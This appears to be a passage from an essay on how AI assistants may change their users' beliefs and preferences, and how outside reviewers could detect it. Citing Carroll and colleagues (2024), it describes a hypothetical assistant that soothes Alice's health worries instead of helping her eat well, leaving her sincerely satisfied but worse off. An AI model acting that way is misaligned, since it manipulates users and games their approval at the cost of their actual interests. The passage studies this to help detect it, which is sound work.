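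Asking the person afterwards can't reliably detect such a change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well, but the assistant finds it easier to satisfy her by soothing her worries about her health. She ends up eating badly but is sincerely happy with the assistant. It would be better to ask her beforehand what kinds of influence she would accept. But her answer can't bind her forever, since she might later change her mind for good reasons.

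Outside reviewers could compare people like Alice with a control group to see whether the assistant was changing its users on average. They could learn something about an individual by pausing her use of the assistant. If Anna went a month without her assistant and her old opinion of the tram came back, the assistant had probably been maintaining the new one. If the new opinion stayed, she might have learned something true, or her new friends might now be maintaining a false belief. The reviewers would have to look at her reasons to find out which.
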